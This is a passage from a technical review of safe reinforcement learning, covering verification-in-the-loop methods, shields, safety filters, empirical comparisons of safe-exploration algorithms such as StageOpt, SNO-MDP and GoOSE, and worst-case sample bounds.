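A failed check usually produces a counterexample, which can guide the repair. Boetius and Leue (2024) list three ways researchers remove counterexamples from supervised networks: adding them to the training data, optimising the network under explicit constraints, or using a special architecture. Engineers must check the network again after each repair, because fixing its behaviour in one state can break it in another.

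Engineers can also replace the network with something easier to verify. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that builds a simple program to imitate a trained neural policy, proves the program safe and uses it as a shield. Training such a program without the network as a teacher often failed to produce a safe one.

Verifying a policy after training works best when training happens in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and when most trained policies turn out to be safe. Engineers can then use any training algorithm and need only one proof. But this proof does not guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

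### Putting the verifier in the training loop

A *learner-verifier loop* trains two networks, a policy and a certificate. The learner proposes a pair, and the verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. Counterexamples become training data for the next attempt.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, built such a loop for systems with random disturbances. Their policies have to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one, with at least a chosen probability p. The certificate is a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a function V that meets four conditions:

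- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

With p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less and must reach 10 before the system can become unsafe. V behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt, and plays games that lose money on average. The gambler's expected wealth never exceeds £1, so the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. The system therefore avoids the unsafe region with probability at least 0.9. It also can't wander forever, because V can't keep falling on average by a fixed amount and stay above zero. Žikelić and colleagues note that without a target, and with no minimum fall required, their certificate becomes a barrier function for random systems.

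#### One pass through the loop

The loop starts with a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 in the target region, −1 in the unsafe region and 0 elsewhere. The method then works as follows:

1. The learner places a grid over the state space and trains V to meet the conditions at the grid points.
2. The verifier checks the starting and unsafe conditions over whole grid cells, using upper and lower bounds on V.
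3. It checks the expected fall at the grid points, with a safety margin that covers the states in between.
4. If every check passes, the method returns the policy with its proof.
5. Otherwise, the learner adds the failed points to its training data and retrains both networks. The verifier makes its grid finer, and the loop repeats until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

The margin in step 3 is τK, where τ is the grid spacing and

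K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If they are 2, 1 and 3, K is 10. With a spacing of 0.01, V must fall on average by more than 0.1 at every grid point the verifier checks. A spacing of 0.001 reduces the required fall to 0.01 but needs 100 times as many points in two dimensions and 10,000 times as many in four. The learner also penalises networks with large Lipschitz constants, because smoother networks can be verified on a coarser grid.

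#### Does it help to learn safety and the task together?

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three small control tasks, with two hidden layers of 128 units in each network and a limit of three hours. They compared it with an extended version of an earlier method, which first learned a certificate for reaching the target and only then worked out what that certificate implied about safety. The table gives the highest probability that each method could prove:

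| Task | Target first, safety afterwards | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

This result supports joint learning, though the earlier method was not designed for safety.

Another experiment started from weaker policies, trained for 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the method could not find a certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved a probability of 96.7 per cent on the two-dimensional system after four passes and 80.9 per cent on collision avoidance after three. It still found no certificate for the pendulum, so the loop needs a reasonable starting policy. The original policies may have been safe despite these failures, because the learner can be unable to find a certificate for a safe policy.

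The training objective inside the loop only pushes the policy towards a valid proof, and has no term for speed, fuel or any other reward. This suits tasks where only reaching the target matters, but a designer who also wants a fast or efficient policy would have to add a term for that, which could conflict with the proof objective.

Other loops use different verifiers and certificates:

- *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that uses Marabou, a verifier that checks networks exactly. For each counterexample, the learner also trains on several nearby points, so that the network doesn't merely memorise a correction at one state.
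- *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) extends the supermartingale method to policies composed of several learned parts.
- *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates, which a constraint solver or the proof language Lean then checks. A proposer can be unreliable without weakening the guarantee, since only certificates that pass the check count.

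A training loop that includes verification takes longer than ordinary training. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a tool that adds verification to the training of standard algorithms. In its experiments, plain training took less time in total, but the tool needed fewer environment steps on most tasks than Trainify, an earlier loop that trains the network on a finite set of state regions and refines the regions where a check fails.

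This kind of loop also doesn't make training safe. Early policies can be dangerous, and the proof covers only the final one. Engineers therefore have to run the loop in a model or simulator unless something else protects the agent.

### REVEL: proving every policy along the way

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, wanted every policy to be safe during learning, even in the worst case. Proving this for a new network after every update was impractical because the best tools of the time could not verify even one of their networks within half an hour. Their algorithm, REVEL, therefore never verifies a network.

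REVEL's policy has three parts: a neural network f, a simple shield g, and an inductive invariant φ that proves the shield safe. In state s, the agent applies this rule:

if every possible result of action f(s) lies in φ, take f(s); otherwise take g(s).

In the lane example, φ is the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the shield is the rule that removes a fifth of the distance. Suppose the car is at 0.4 and the network's action could leave it anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55. Since 0.55 is outside φ, the shield replaces that action and leaves the car between 0.22 and 0.42. The combined policy is safe whatever action the network proposes.

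REVEL starts with a safe shield that engineers write by hand. Because a fixed shield can limit the agent's performance, REVEL then improves the shield in a three-step cycle.

1. *Lift:* train a network to imitate the shield, and combine the two in the rule above.
2. *Update:* improve the network with ordinary reinforcement learning. The shield and its invariant don't change, so the agent remains safe.
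3. *Project:* build a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, and prove it safe.

The shields are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the state space into regions and use a linear rule in each. In the projection step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a separate rule to each half. It keeps the split if the new shield imitates the policy better. While fitting a rule, it only has to prove that similar rules within about one training step are safe, so it doesn't have to verify all possible shields.

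#### Results and costs

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. On seven of them, it matched or beat DDPG, a standard algorithm with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. It outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety constraint on eight tasks during training. In a cruise control task, the car with the fixed shield braked early, while REVEL's car closed the gap to the car ahead faster and braked later without hitting it.

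On eight tasks, REVEL spent most of its computing time proving shields safe, averaging 87 per cent. On one task with an obstacle, it spent about 1.2 hours updating the network and 7.7 hours updating the shield. On the pendulum and cruise control tasks, whose safety properties were simpler, shield updates took only 8 and 5 per cent of the time.

Frequent interventions by the shield also slow learning. The shield's action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from the steps where the shield intervenes. The regret bound that Anderson and colleagues proved is therefore looser when the shield intervenes more often.

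A method can also protect the agent during learning by limiting how each update changes the policy. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) does this for budgets on total expected cost. The method starts from a policy within the budget and builds a Lyapunov function L that acts as an allowance for future cost. If L is 8 in the current state and the next step costs 1, the new policy may move only to states where L averages at most 7. A policy that obeys this rule everywhere stays within the budget, so the method can enforce a limit on the whole run by checking each state separately.

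### Proving a filter before training

If the hazards are known in advance, engineers can finish the safety proof before training starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter that blocks any action that could lead to a violation, then let the agent learn by any method.

Their simplest example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save heating energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level.

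The shield comes from a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses the flows within the stated limits. Solving the game gives all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow and no outflow would fill the tank.

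The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. In both cases the shield interferes as little as possible, given its model. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could make that action lead to a violation.

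On these small problems, computing a shield took less than a second for the water tank game, which had 602 states, and 2 seconds each for a 9 by 9 grid and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. Computing time depends on the safety rules and the simplified model, not on details that matter only for reward. In all the experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and they often learned faster because they wasted no time on crashes.

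Recent tools have made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid-world simulator with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. The designer can choose how much risk the shield tolerates. The software can generate the model because the simulator already contains the rules of its world, but for a real robot somebody still has to write those rules.

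#### Verifiably Safe Exploration: from camera images to the best safe policy

A shield needs the positions of hazards at each moment, but many robots have only camera images. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) train an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. A filter checks each action against those objects' positions. The policy learns from the whole image, so the detector doesn't have to find objects that affect only the reward.

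The filter's rules come from a model that engineers have proved safe with a theorem prover. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the rule allows acceleration a only if

2B (gap − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where v is the speed, B the braking power, T the longest time until the next decision and ε an allowance for detection errors. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and decides once a second. Holding its speed would take it 10 metres before the next decision, and it would then need another 10 to stop. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would raise the total from 20 to 25.4 metres. With an allowance of half a metre and a gap of 22 metres, the filter lets the vehicle hold its speed but not accelerate.

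If an action fails the test, the filter picks a safe one at random. Hunt and colleagues proved that the agent then stays safe throughout learning, under four assumptions:

- The detector locates every safety-relevant object to within ε.
- The starting states are safe, and the agent always has at least one safe action after any series of safe actions.
- The model of the environment includes everything that can really happen.
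- The model of the agent's behaviour includes everything that the agent can do.

They also proved that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy without the filter, it converges to the best safe policy with it. They treat the filter as part of the environment. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward in the filtered environment as in the original. Any policy in the filtered environment behaves like some safe policy in the original, because the filter replaces its unsafe actions with safe ones. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns as much as the best safe policy in the original.

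The result depends on the safety model and on the learning algorithm, which must converge in the filtered environment. That environment poses a different decision problem from the unfiltered one, and neural network training rarely comes with a convergence guarantee. "Best safe policy" also means the best one that the filter allows. If the model overestimates braking distances, the filter rules out some safe policies, and the agent can never learn them.

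Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without the filter on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with filter | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

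The filter reduced reward slightly or not at all, and on cruise control the agent did much better with it. In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle created new mess that the agent could earn reward for clearing up, so reward alone encouraged unsafe behaviour.

A filter works best when a few known quantities determine safety and only the reward is unknown. In the twelve-cell corridor, a filter with a correct map would block the move from cell 10 to cell 11 and allow every other move. The agent would not need to explore to learn which moves are safe, but it would still have to find the reward in cell 4.

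### How often does a trained policy pass?

Whether to verify a policy after training or during it depends largely on the pass rate. In an invented example, training takes 10 hours, the final check takes 1 hour, and engineers restart from scratch after a failure. If each policy passes with probability p, they need 1/p attempts on average, so the expected total is 11/p hours. Checking during training takes 20 hours, made up of the same 10 hours of training and twenty half-hour checks.

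| Policies that pass the final check | Expected total, check at the end | Total, check in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 55 hours | 20 hours |
| 11 in 20 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 9 in 10 | 12.2 hours | 20 hours |

Repairing a failed policy narrows the gap. Suppose one policy in five passes, but each failure leads to 2 hours of further training and another 1-hour check, with the same chance of success. The engineers will see four failures on average, so the expected total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 hours, close to the 20 hours for the loop.

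The loop could also take far longer than in the table. If proofs took 87 per cent of the total time, as they did on REVEL's eight harder tasks, a run with 10 hours of network training would take about 77 hours overall. Checking at the end would then be faster if more than about one policy in seven passed. A filter that takes seconds to compute adds almost nothing to the 10 hours, but engineers may need days or weeks to write and prove its model.

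The formula 11/p also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. If the reward encourages every policy to take the same unsafe shortcut, all of them may fail for the same reason, and retraining won't help until the engineers change the reward or add a constraint. Each attempt also repeats the environment steps. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot five attempts need five times as many trials as one, and without a shield the robot is unprotected in all of them.

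## How much safety exploration a good policy needs: the direct comparisons

Two-stage methods explore all the states an agent can safely reach, while joint and goal-directed methods usually explore fewer. Researchers disagree about whether the extra exploration is worthwhile. Several teams have compared the designs directly, and their results seem to conflict, because two-stage methods do better in some tests and much worse in others. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the teams scored the agents.

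The twelve-cell corridor shows how much the score affects an agent's behaviour. The two-stage agent walks to cell 10 before it settles in cell 4. The goal-directed agent stops exploring in cell 4 if it is given an upper bound of 1 on every cell's reward. The joint agent that looks only one step ahead never leaves cell 2.

| Agent | Reward per step at the end | Total reward, first 20 steps | Total reward, first 200 steps | Cells where it took readings |
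|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 1 | 8.5 | 188.5 | 9 |
| Goal-directed | 1 | 18.4 | 198.4 | 3 |
| Joint, one step ahead | 0.3 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 1 |

The final policies of the two-stage and goal-directed agents perform equally well. The two-stage agent earns less than half as much reward as the goal-directed one over the first 20 steps, but only 5 per cent less over 200 steps. Ranking agents by the number of readings alone would put the one that never leaves cell 2 first, so that count is useful only for comparing agents that reach the same result.

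### The quality of the final choice

#### StageOpt against SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt and SafeOpt on the best option each had tried so far and the size of the region each had certified. They drew random reward and safety functions on a 25 by 25 grid of options and tested three versions of the problem. The first had one safety function and the second had three. The third had one, but the agent learned only whether each option was better than the one before it. For each version, they drew 30 sets of functions and ran both algorithms from each of 10 safe seeds, giving 300 pairs of runs. Each run lasted 100 iterations.

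StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found its best option sooner. The gain seems to have been small. Sui and colleagues show it only as curves, without a number, and for the simplest version, which they plot separately, they say the two algorithms performed similarly. Both expanded the region in much the same way during the first 40 iterations, so any difference arose later.

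They also tested constrained expected improvement, an older method that considers only options whose chance of being unsafe is below a set limit, and picks the one with the largest expected improvement over the current best. To match the other algorithms' guarantee over 100 iterations, they had to set that limit at 0.1 per cent per iteration, which made the method so cautious that it failed to find the best option.

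Two features of the test make it hard to attribute StageOpt's lead to separation. The reward function had ten times the amplitude of the safety functions, a mismatch of scales that StageOpt was designed to handle. StageOpt was also the only algorithm to use GP-UCB to search for reward, and Sui and colleagues attribute its better choices to GP-UCB in a run they illustrate step by step. Comparing StageOpt with an algorithm that alternated between expanding the safe region and running GP-UCB would have shown how much the agent gains by finishing the expansion first.

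The score also suits a two-stage method, because it counts only the best option found so far and so never drops when the agent tries a poor one. StageOpt could spend up to 80 of its 100 iterations on expansion without hurting its final score, provided that it found a good option in the last 20.

#### The spinal cord trial

The clinical test compared StageOpt with a physician. One tetraplegic patient took part in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks, and in each trial a 32-channel electrode delivered a single stimulation pattern. The physicians were confident that StageOpt had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern, and from about trial 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physician's best choice. If the trials were evenly spaced, that improvement took about seven weeks.

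This is good evidence that a two-stage method can work safely on a person. It doesn't show that separating the stages helped, because the patient did not try patterns chosen by SafeOpt or any other algorithm. Part of the gain in grip over the physician's choice could also have come from ten weeks of practice or from recovery. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response stay the same.

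#### Measuring only what could change the recommendation

Hübotter and colleagues also scored algorithms by their final choice, and their results favoured exploring with a goal. Their rule takes the reading that is most informative about a set of targets. In this test, the targets were all the options that could still turn out to be the best safe one, whether or not the agent had certified them. One version of the rule, VTL, minimises the total variance at the targets, while the other, ITL, minimises their joint entropy, which also accounts for how the targets depend on one another.

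The baselines were three versions of SafeOpt, one of which had the true Lipschitz constants, and ISE, an algorithm that only expands the safe region. The metric was *simple regret*, the gap in reward between the best option the agent could safely reach and the one it would recommend now. If those options are worth 10 and 9, simple regret is 1, however poor the agent's earlier trials were.

The tests covered a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional synthetic task, with 10 random seeds each, and a third task, with 25 seeds, in which the agent tuned a quadcopter's controller. ITL and VTL matched or beat the other algorithms on all three, with VTL slightly ahead. Hübotter and colleagues say ITL and VTL beat SafeOpt on the one-dimensional and quadcopter tasks because SafeOpt expands the safe region more cautiously and expands it even in directions already known to be poor. On the two-dimensional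 task, ISE did poorly because it never switched from expanding the region to searching for reward.

Simple regret does not count reward gained or lost during exploration, so a goal-directed rule can do better only by reaching a good recommendation in fewer readings. The result is therefore stronger evidence for exploring with a goal than higher reward during learning would be.

It has weaknesses too. Hübotter and colleagues say the synthetic tasks demonstrate the shortcomings of existing methods, so other tasks might show a smaller lead. Their main comparison leaves out StageOpt. Part of the lead over SafeOpt comes from less cautious expansion, which a two-stage method could also adopt.

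#### SNO-MDP on a synthetic grid

For agents that have to travel, Wachi and Sui built a simulated world called GP-Safety-Gym. They generated random reward and safety functions on a 20 by 20 grid and let the agent observe both functions in its own square and the neighbouring ones. They scored the agent on its average reward over the most recent 50 steps, so even a long period of mapping that ends before those steps doesn't lower the final score.

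SNO-MDP eventually earned as much reward as an agent that knew the grid from the start. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, earned less, and so did the joint method, SafeExpOpt-MDP. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck in a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action.

This confirms that a joint agent can settle too early, as its critics feared. It doesn't show that the agent needed a complete map, because the version of SNO-MDP tested here used ES², which ends mapping once leaving the certified region could no longer increase the reward. In a separate comparison of stopping rules, P-ES², which accounts for the probability that uncertified areas are safe, reached a high reward sooner than ES².

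### Reward earned while learning

#### SNO-MDP on Mars terrain

Wachi and Sui changed the score in their second experiment, and the ranking changed with it. They took real elevation data for a 40 by 30 grid on Mars, treated slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe and added a smooth random reward. This time they counted the reward collected over the whole episode, as a fraction of what an agent that knew both functions would have collected:

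| Method | Normalised reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP (joint) | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, complete mapping first | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP (mapping only) | 0.34 | 0 |

The joint method collected 20 per cent more reward than the pure two-stage version, although on the synthetic grid it had ended below SNO-MDP with ES². Both results make sense because a joint agent can earn reward from the start and then get stuck at a mediocre level, while a two-stage agent earns little during mapping and a lot afterwards.

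The total therefore depends on the length of the episode. Suppose the pure two-stage agent earned reward at SafeMDP's rate of 0.34 while mapping and at the full rate of 1 afterwards, without discounting. A total of 0.49 would then mean that mapping took about 77 per cent of the episode. If the episode were a quarter longer, mapping would take about 62 per cent of it and the total would rise to 0.59. The two-stage agent would then match the joint agent, provided that the joint agent's average stayed the same.

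The effect of early stopping is easier to interpret, because three rows of the table show the same algorithm with different stopping rules. Compared with complete mapping, ES² raised the score from 0.49 to 0.78 and recovered 57 per cent of the reward lost to complete mapping. The discount factor probably helped. Wachi and Sui used 0.9 on Mars and 0.99 on the synthetic grid. At 0.9, a reward 20 steps away is worth 12 per cent of an immediate one, compared with 82 per cent at 0.99. The lower factor means that distant ground is rarely worth certifying, so the agent can stop mapping sooner.

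The table gives one figure per method, without the spread or the number of runs. The difference between 0.49 and 0.78 is large enough that it would probably appear again if the experiment were repeated, but the order of 0.78 and 0.81 could easily reverse on another patch of terrain. Even the joint method's lead over complete mapping is uncertain, because a single random reward function might happen to place high rewards near the starting point.

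#### GoOSE against StageOpt and SafeOpt

Turchetta and colleagues scored GoOSE, StageOpt and SafeOpt by average regret, which is how far the options an algorithm has tried so far fall short, on average, of the best option it could have reached safely. Options tried only to learn about safety count as much as any others. If the best option is worth 10 and the agent tries options worth 2, 2 and 10, its average regret is (8 + 8 + 0) / 3, or about 5.3, even though it has found the best option.

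The tests used 40 random functions over 200 points on a line and 10 random functions over a 25 by 25 grid. GoOSE used GP-UCB to propose options. Its regret fell faster than that of either other algorithm in both tests, and its lead was greater on the grid, where the safe region has a longer boundary. As with StageOpt's synthetic tests, the results appear as curves rather than numbers.

The cause is that StageOpt, as noted earlier, keeps measuring near the safety threshold even after it has certified the best option as safe. Although the agent may not yet know that this option is the best, it could check whether any other option might still beat it, rather than completing the map. GoOSE makes this check through GP-UCB, but StageOpt's first stage does not.

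However, the set-up exaggerates the regret that StageOpt incurs by measuring options near the safety threshold. For simplicity, Turchetta and colleagues used the same function for reward and safety, so the options closest to the threshold are also the worst that the agent may safely try. If the threshold is 0 and the best option is worth 2, every measurement at the threshold adds a regret of almost 2. If reward were unrelated to safety, options near the threshold would on average be no worse than others, and measuring them would add less regret. Using one function also excludes the case that StageOpt was designed for, in which reward and safety are very different quantities.

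#### SageDynX against a fixed period of exploration

Prajapat and colleagues report the largest gap between two designs. In one simulated task, a drone with unknown aerodynamics had to fly a heart-shaped path. In the other, a car whose exact response to the controls was unknown had to follow a line round an oval track. Their two-stage baseline explored the dynamics for a fixed period, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, and then followed the path as well as it could. Another baseline did no learning and relied on a small amount of prior data.

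Regret in these tests was the distance at each moment between the agent and a *clairvoyant* agent that knew the dynamics from the start. SageDynX's cumulative regret, averaged over 10 random seeds, was about a tenth of the baselines' in both tasks. Prajapat and colleagues observed no violations of the safety constraints.

The fixed exploration period accounts for part of this gap, possibly most of it. Both paths were divided into 500 steps, and the drone explored for the time one full circuit takes, the car for the time two take. That is a long time to learn such simple models. The drone's model had 21 features with unknown weights, and because its state has six components, 500 steps can provide 3,000 numbers for estimating them. The car's model had nine such features and its state has four components, so 1,000 steps can provide 4,000 numbers.

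The baseline could probably have switched to its task much earlier. Prajapat and colleagues modelled it on an algorithm that stops exploring when no safe plan leads to a sufficiently uncertain state, but the baseline explored for its full period regardless.

The length of exploration strongly affects regret. Suppose a drone is 2 metres from its proper position on average while exploring, and follows the path perfectly afterwards. An agent that explores for 500 steps then accumulates a regret of 1,000, and one that explores for 50 steps accumulates 100. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the chosen length of exploration. If the two-stage agent had stopped exploring after 100 steps, its regret would have been 200, only twice that of the 50-step agent.

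Measuring performance by regret also favours SageDynX. An agent in a pure exploration phase isn't trying to follow the path, so nearly every step counts as a failure. Prajapat and colleagues report that the baseline's regret began to fall once it started on the task. A running total of distances cannot fall, so their plots presumably show an average per step. Either way, the improvement suggests that the baseline had learned something useful, but too late to do well on this measure.

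Whether the measure is fair depends on the task. A car that spends two laps of a five-lap race exploring will lose the race. But if the car will drive the track for a year, two laps of exploration hardly matter, and the accuracy of its final driving is a better test. A fuller comparison would have tested the baseline with several exploration lengths and reported how closely each agent followed the path at the end.

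Both tasks also gave the agent the reward function in advance, which suits a goal-directed method. Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a pendulum as well, but only against the agent that never learned, so that test provides no evidence about separation.

### Readings taken and distance travelled

Turchetta and colleagues also tested how much exploration an agent needs to find a safe route to a fixed destination. They compared GoOSE and SafeExpOpt-MDP with SafeMDP, which maps the safe region without regard to the destination. They counted the readings each algorithm took before finding its first safe route, and added up the cost of its moves while exploring.

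The synthetic part used 800 random worlds, 100 at each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 squares. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer readings than SafeMDP. The other part used real terrain from 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of starting points and destinations in each, and maps of 100 to 150 squares a side. The results are geometric means relative to SafeMDP:

| Method | Readings before the first route | Cost of moves while exploring |
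|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 38.4% | 0.7% |

GoOSE's saving in readings was larger on Mars than in the synthetic worlds, which Turchetta and colleagues attribute to the larger maps. The number of squares to certify along a route grows roughly with the width of the map, while the number in the whole region grows with the square of the width, so a goal-directed agent can skip more squares on a larger map.

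SafeExpOpt-MDP needed 28 per cent more readings than GoOSE, but its movement cost was about 18 times lower. It chooses each move by the cost and value of the steps ahead, which does not favour crossing the map for one informative reading. GoOSE chooses where to measure first and then travels there. Distance probably matters more than the number of readings for a rover, but a physician choosing stimulation patterns has no distance to save.

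Turchetta and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, lowering a target's priority when it is far from the agent. They did not test this, so it is unclear how many extra readings the shorter trips would require. GoOSE also has an advantage that the table does not show. It is guaranteed to find a safe route if there is one that the agent can certify to the required accuracy, whereas SafeExpOpt-MDP may never find it.

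SafeMDP is a weak baseline here because it cannot use a destination, so almost any method that heads for the goal should beat it. But a strict two-stage agent would have needed at least as many readings as SafeMDP, because it would finish the map before setting off. Turchetta and colleagues stopped counting SafeMDP's readings once a route appeared.

The Mars agents also started with a Gaussian process that Turchetta and colleagues had tuned on 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations on each map. In practice, such measurements might come from satellite images. An agent with a poorer model of the terrain could misjudge which uncertified ground is likely to be safe, and might take more readings on routes that turn out to be useless.

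### Which measure favours which design?

Two-stage methods do well if only the final policy counts and the agent has plenty of time. They avoid the local optima that trapped SafeExpOpt-MDP, and any reward lost during mapping does not affect the score. But none of these experiments shows a complete map leading to a better final policy than goal-directed exploration. When the number of readings is limited, the results of Hübotter and colleagues suggest that goal-directed exploration also gives a better final choice.

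The other two designs earn more reward during learning. Complete mapping lost every comparison that used this measure, to a joint method and to early stopping on Mars terrain, and to GoOSE and SageDynX elsewhere. The size of the loss depends on how long the run and the exploration phase are, and on how poor the rewards are near the safety threshold. Experimenters chose all three, so a tenfold gap in one test does not predict the gap in another.

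Goal-directed methods needed the fewest readings to reach a stated result, while the joint method had by far the lowest travel cost. Goal-directed methods should save the most readings when the agent knows where its goal is, as it did in the route-finding tests.

In all five sets of experiments, the researchers tested their own algorithm and chose the tasks, the algorithms to compare it with and the main score. Most of the comparisons also change several things at once, such as how the algorithm chooses readings, optimises reward and certifies new options. The clearest evidence comes from the SNO-MDP runs on Mars terrain, because Wachi and Sui kept the algorithm the same and changed only how it decided to stop mapping. Those runs support mapping until more safe ground could no longer improve the policy, but they cover only one small patch of terrain.

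## Worst-case sample bounds for separate and combined learning

In the experiments, the ranking of the designs depended on the task, the length of the run and the score used. Mathematical bounds avoid those choices because they hold for every problem that meets the stated assumptions. An upper bound is a maximum on the steps or regret of one particular algorithm, while a lower bound is a figure that no algorithm can beat on every problem.

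The bounds below don't show that finishing safety exploration first is wasteful in principle. Showing that would require a lower bound for two-stage methods that is higher than an upper bound for some other design. Several of the bounds differ, but mostly because of their proof methods or assumptions.

### How long can it take to map the safe region?

Wachi and Sui proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SNO-MDP finishes mapping the safe region by step t\*, the smallest whole number for which

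t\* / (β Γ) ≥ C |R| D / ε².

This has the same form as SafeOpt's condition, with an extra factor D for travel. D is the diameter of the map, the number of steps between the two states furthest apart. As before, |R| counts the safely reachable states, β sets the width of the safety bounds, and Γ is the most information about safety that the readings could provide. C is 8 / ln(1 + 1/ω²), where ω is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

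On a 20 by 20 grid with 300 safe, reachable squares, the longest trip, from corner to corner, is 38 moves. With noise of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, C is 1.73 and the right-hand side is 1.73 × 300 × 38 / 0.01, or about 2 million. Doubling ε to 0.2 divides this by four. The right-hand side must still be multiplied by β and Γ, so if they are 2 and 50, the limit with ε at 0.1 is about 200 million steps.

A sensible agent would need far fewer steps than the worst-case limit, even if it learned about each square separately, without using smoothness. With β = 2, eight readings in a square narrow its interval to 0.1, so 300 squares need 2,400 readings. Even if every reading required a trip of 38 moves, the total would be about 91,000 steps, less than a two-thousandth of the limit.

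The proof for StageOpt, whose bound has nearly the same form, shows where the excess comes from. Sui and colleagues first limit how many readings can pass before the safe set either grows or is complete. They then allow for a safe set that grows by only one option at a time, which multiplies the limit by |R|. This calculation treats the agent as if it started learning afresh after each expansion, although it actually keeps all its data. SNO-MDP's bound also includes up to D steps of travel for every reading.

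#### What does the second stage add?

StageOpt has no travel, so its first stage needs at most about

C (|R| + 1) β² Γ / ε²

readings. (The β is squared because Sui and colleagues set the safety bounds β standard deviations from the prediction, while Wachi and Sui use √β. Both papers take β from the same theorem, and in the form Sui and colleagues quote, it supports the wider bounds. With those, SNO-MDP's limit in the example would double.)

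For the second stage, which searches for reward, Sui and colleagues' condition simplifies to a bound of about 32 β² Γ / ζ² readings, where ζ is the permitted shortfall in reward. If both stages have the same β, Γ and accuracy, and 300 options are safe, the second stage adds 32 / (1.73 × 301), or 6 per cent, to the first stage's bound.

SafeOpt, which interleaves safety verification with reward optimisation, has a bound with the same factors as StageOpt's first stage. Separating the two tasks therefore adds only a small term to the worst-case bound. This doesn't prove that the two algorithms need similar numbers of samples in practice, because both bounds are far too high.

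### The cost of stopping early

ES² lets SNO-MDP stop mapping once leaving the certified region could no longer pay. Wachi and Sui's theorem for this version replaces t\* with the actual stopping time t̃. The agent is then near-optimal at all but t̃ steps, so an earlier stop leaves fewer steps outside the guarantee. But the permitted shortfall from the optimal value becomes

V_max (δ + Σ / r_max), with Σ = ½ √(C α Γ / t̃),

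where r_max is the largest possible reward per step, V_max is r_max / (1 − γ), and C, α and Γ now describe the reward model. The sooner the agent stops, the larger Σ is, because it has had less time to learn about reward.

Suppose r_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy is worth more than 10. With δ = 0.01, C = 1.73, and α and Γ held at 2 and 50, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Steps before mapping stops | Permitted shortfall, out of 10 |
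|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.7 |

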